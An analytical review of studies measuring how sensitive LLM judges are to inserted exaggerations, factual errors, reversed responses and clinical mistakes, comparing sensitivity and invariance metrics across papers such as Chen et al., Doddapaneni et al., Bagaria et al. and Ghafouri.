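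Human annotators confirmed that 246 of Chen and colleagues' 288 exaggerating edits made a sentence claim more than its evidence supported. Of these, 116 widened the claim's *scope* (the range of cases it covers) and 130 raised its *strength* (how firmly it is stated for those cases).

Averaged across the seven judges, exaggerations changed 31.9% of verdicts (a sensitivity of 0.319) and harmless edits changed 5.5% (an invariance of 0.945). The judges did respond to the exaggerations, but about two thirds of them left the verdict unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable but much less responsive than their reliability suggests. The high invariance is partly a result of the cuts, which the researchers chose to keep it above 0.90. The main finding is therefore the low sensitivity at those cuts.

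Three features of the test affect how far this result reaches:

- Without the excluded length edits, the harmless edits changed only formatting, register or the order of clauses. Since padding moves some judges, invariance would probably be lower with a wider set.
- The annotators compared the two sentences side by side, while the judges graded each sentence separately. The judges had the harder task, so their low sensitivity doesn't show that people would have done better at it.
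- All seven judges are small or inexpensive models. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, only 0.093. Stronger models may do better.

Chen and colleagues say their study covers four domains, but they don't report results for each domain separately, and their published prompts edit only scientific sentences.

Their second main finding is that judges detect wider scope more often than greater strength. The sensitivity is 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121. When the researchers resampled the source sentences, the 95% interval for the gap was 0.052 to 0.189. The gap was 0.125 among the edits on which all three annotators agreed, so unclear edits don't explain it. All seven judges had a gap in the same direction, although Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.003. That model changed its verdict for just 11 scope edits and 12 strength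 edits.

The results for the individual edits are less tidy:

| Edit | Group | Pairs | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general statement | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
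| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |

Removing the conditions is a strength edit, but judges noticed it more often than two of the four scope edits. Resampling sentences doesn't address this overlap, because the comparison of scope with strength depends on only seven kinds of edit. There are 35 ways to divide them into groups of four and three. If each kind counts equally, three of those divisions, including the actual one, give a gap at least as large in the same direction. A random division would do so about 9% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that the distinction between scope and strength is what matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping, tried after they saw the data, explains more of the variation between edits (50% compared with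 40%).

The model that verified the edits showed a similar pattern. It identified the edited sentence as claiming more in 24.1% of 957 scope pairs and 8.8% of 794 strength pairs. This supports the pattern with another model, but the kinds of edit were the same, and people had not confirmed which sentence claimed more for most of those pairs.

The low figure for removed hedges could reflect two effects that partly cancel, rather than simple inattention. Deleting "may" makes a claim less accurate, which should lower its grade, but it also removes an expression of doubt, and judges tend to penalize doubt. The signed change in the grade would help distinguish a judge that ignores the deletion from one that rewards it, but the published results only count changed verdicts.

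The paper's abstract also states that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, which would explain why such instructions can make models overgeneralize more. This claim is a prediction, since the effects have not been measured, according to the section on that experiment.

### Earlier tests with inserted errors

Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, research on judges had measured invariance but never sensitivity. Elsewhere, they acknowledge a study of judges that compare text with images. There they claim only that no earlier work had measured invariance and sensitivity together, for text, with people deciding which verdicts should change. Doddapaneni and colleagues had done this two years earlier.

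The study started with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written to 500 prompts. The same model inserted errors into them, such as a wrong name, a miscalculation or a missing step. Graduate students compared every edited answer with the original and decided whether it deserved a lower score. The final set had 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless edits, mostly paraphrases. Five models then judged the answers, and the study reported how often the score or verdict stayed the same for each group.

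The headline result was that the judges missed more than half of the errors on average. Doddapaneni and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 Turbo detected errors better with simple scoring prompts than with detailed ones. Their own results for harmless edits cast doubt on this:

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | Scores changed by factual errors | Scores changed by harmless edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
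| Score only | 33% | 17% | 16 points |
| Explanation, then score | 46% | 29% | 17 points |
| Explanation and score with a rubric | 27% | 4% | 23 points |

The judge was most sensitive to factual errors when asked for an explanation without a rubric, but it also changed its score after 29% of the harmless edits. After subtracting score changes on harmless edits, the judge was slightly more sensitive with the rubric prompt, though the remaining differences are too small to rank the prompts with confidence. The rubric prompt used a coarse scale of 1 to 3, which reduces score changes of every kind. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 slightly improved error detection.

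Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the error but the score stayed the same. In these cases, the judge detected the error but gave it too little weight.

Chen and colleagues' claim to be the first is therefore wrong, even in its narrower form. Their study added the comparison at similar invariance, annotators who didn't know which sentence was the edited one, and smaller edits. Doddapaneni and colleagues' annotators knew which answer was the original, which may have made them more willing to accept that the other one was worse.

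A study of essay scoring from the same year also measured reactions to inserted errors. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, edited 1,100 essays by learners of English and compared how several scoring models reacted. BERT had learned from thousands of essays with human scores, while GPT-4 Turbo worked only from instructions. These are the average changes on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Edit | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo |
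|---|---|---|
| Correct all language errors | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Misspell 30% of the words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Swap 30% of the words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −0.80 |
| Break subject–verb agreement in half the sentences | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences across the whole essay | −0.01 | −0.29 |

BERT agreed much more closely with human raters than GPT-4 Turbo did (0.74 versus 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it gave almost the same score to an essay when its sentences were put in random order. Well-organized essays probably also tend to have fewer spelling mistakes and richer vocabulary, so a model can predict human scores without following the argument. Shuffling the sentences reveals this problem, which can't be detected by measuring agreement with people on existing texts.

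GPT-4 Turbo lowered its score for shuffled essays, but its written feedback rarely showed why. In a second collection of essays by school students, annotators read only the feedback on the original and edited versions. They detected shuffling across the whole essay in 20% of cases and swapped words in 80%.

Wang and colleagues included no harmless edits, so they measured whether scores respond to errors but not whether scores stay the same when an edit shouldn't matter. Random reactions to wording should mostly cancel in their signed averages. They also left factual content alone, because changing it would inevitably change the language too. Their results are therefore about errors of language and organization.

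### Reversed responses in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with criteria that clinicians wrote for judging the responses. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it to test whether a judge reverses its verdict when the response does. They chose one criterion for each of 500 conversations. A small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to meet the criterion and another to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response separately, which gave 493 usable pairs:

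| Response meant to meet the criterion | Response meant to violate it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to meet it | Judged to violate it | 186 | 37.7% |
| Judged to violate it | Judged to meet it | 88 | 17.8% |
| Judged to meet it | Judged to meet it | 107 | 21.7% |
| Judged to violate it | Judged to violate it | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the 186 pairs in the first row show the expected reversal. The paper reports that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6% of pairs, but the figure calculated from its counts is 44.4%.

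These results show why sensitivity should take direction into account. The judge's sensitivity would be 55.6% by Chen and colleagues' definition, because the verdict changed in 274 of the 493 pairs. But 88 of those changes were in the wrong direction. Subtracting them from the 186 expected changes leaves 98 pairs, or 19.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for each response would change its verdict in half the pairs, equally often in each direction, so its net result would be zero.

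All this assumes that the correct verdict did reverse. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they don't report how many were sound or how often readers agreed. They acknowledge that faulty responses or ambiguous criteria may have contributed to the result. This is a strong assumption because Mistral-7B had to succeed twice in each pair. If each response had an independent 80% chance of coming out as intended, the correct verdict would reverse as expected in only 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), so even a perfect judge would score 64%. At a success rate of 60%, a perfect judge would show the expected reversal in 36% of pairs and the wrong one in 16%, which is close to Qwen's results.

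A success rate that low is unlikely after a manual check, so Qwen probably made many mistakes, but the published results don't show which errors were Qwen's and which were Mistral's. Some of HealthBench's criteria also describe things a response should *not* do. A response meets such a criterion by doing the unwanted thing, and either model could easily have confused meeting the criterion with giving good advice, which might explain some of the 88 reversals in the wrong direction.

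Both responses were also newly written, so they can differ in much more than the criterion. A stricter test would edit one passage in an existing response, have clinicians judge both versions without knowing which was which, and count only the pairs in which their verdict reversed.

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the *criterion*. Qwen reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. This test has a further weakness, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If "names the correct starting dose" becomes "names a wrong starting dose", a response that names no dose fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. Qwen failed the response on both criteria in 82.4% of the Gemma cases. Some of those verdicts may be correct, so the figures don't show how often the judge ignored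 the criterion.

### Errors the judge isn't asked about or can't see

A judge may fail to penalize a serious error because its instructions don't cover it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had a language model insert single errors into answers to medical questions, including overconfident diagnoses, overgeneralized findings and wrong doses. Another model then scored the original and edited answers against the same criteria, and often gave both the same score. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score.

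Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked these edits in 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each pair agreed only 69.2% of the time, below Chen and colleagues' standard of 75%, so it was less clear which individual errors mattered.

If no criterion mentions the dose, a model that applies the criteria correctly will give both answers the same score, so the fault lies in the criteria. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues examined which criteria distinguished the two. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts and rescored the most difficult pairs, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. With a tie counted as half a success, the rate at which the scores identified the correct answer fell from 79.2% to 66.2%.

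Adding criteria for known types of error and checking facts against retrieved sources both improved detection. But they also flagged some of the original answers, so measuring only the errors they caught would overstate the improvement.

A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six judges on records of AI agents working in simulated hospital files. A program inserted one error into a correct record, for example by multiplying a dose by ten, deleting a required laboratory check or switching to another patient. This gave 416 faulty records. Each judge assessed the correct and faulty versions separately, and Ghafouri calculated

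paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flagged only the faulty version − pairs where it flagged only the correct one) / all pairs

This is the same subtraction as for the HealthBench pairs, and it gives no credit to a judge that flags everything. The results depended heavily on what the judges could see. In all four rows below, their instructions were to check each step for errors:

| Evidence shown to the judge | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the final answer | Correct records flagged |
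|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the hospital system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged about half of the faulty records and the same share of correct ones. If an error leaves the final answer unchanged, both versions look identical to such a judge, so even a better model could not tell them apart. When the same judges also saw the hospital data, they distinguished most of the pairs. These errors are more blatant than Chen and colleagues' exaggerations, and a judge can often find them by comparing two values. The low sensitivity to exaggerations therefore may not extend to plain errors that the judge has the evidence to check.

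A judge given all the evidence may still look only at the outcome. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test for this using solutions to math problems. One edit changes a number in the middle of the working but keeps the correct final answer, and another changes only the final answer. A judge that accepts the first edit but rejects the second is probably checking the answer without following the working.

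In Ghafouri's study, adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at detecting misreported clinical values, lowering discrimination for those errors by 0.18. The reasoning may have repeated the wrong value or made it sound plausible. An analyst who inserts a factual error into an answer should therefore check whether the surrounding explanation supports or contradicts the false value, since this could change how often the judge detects the error.
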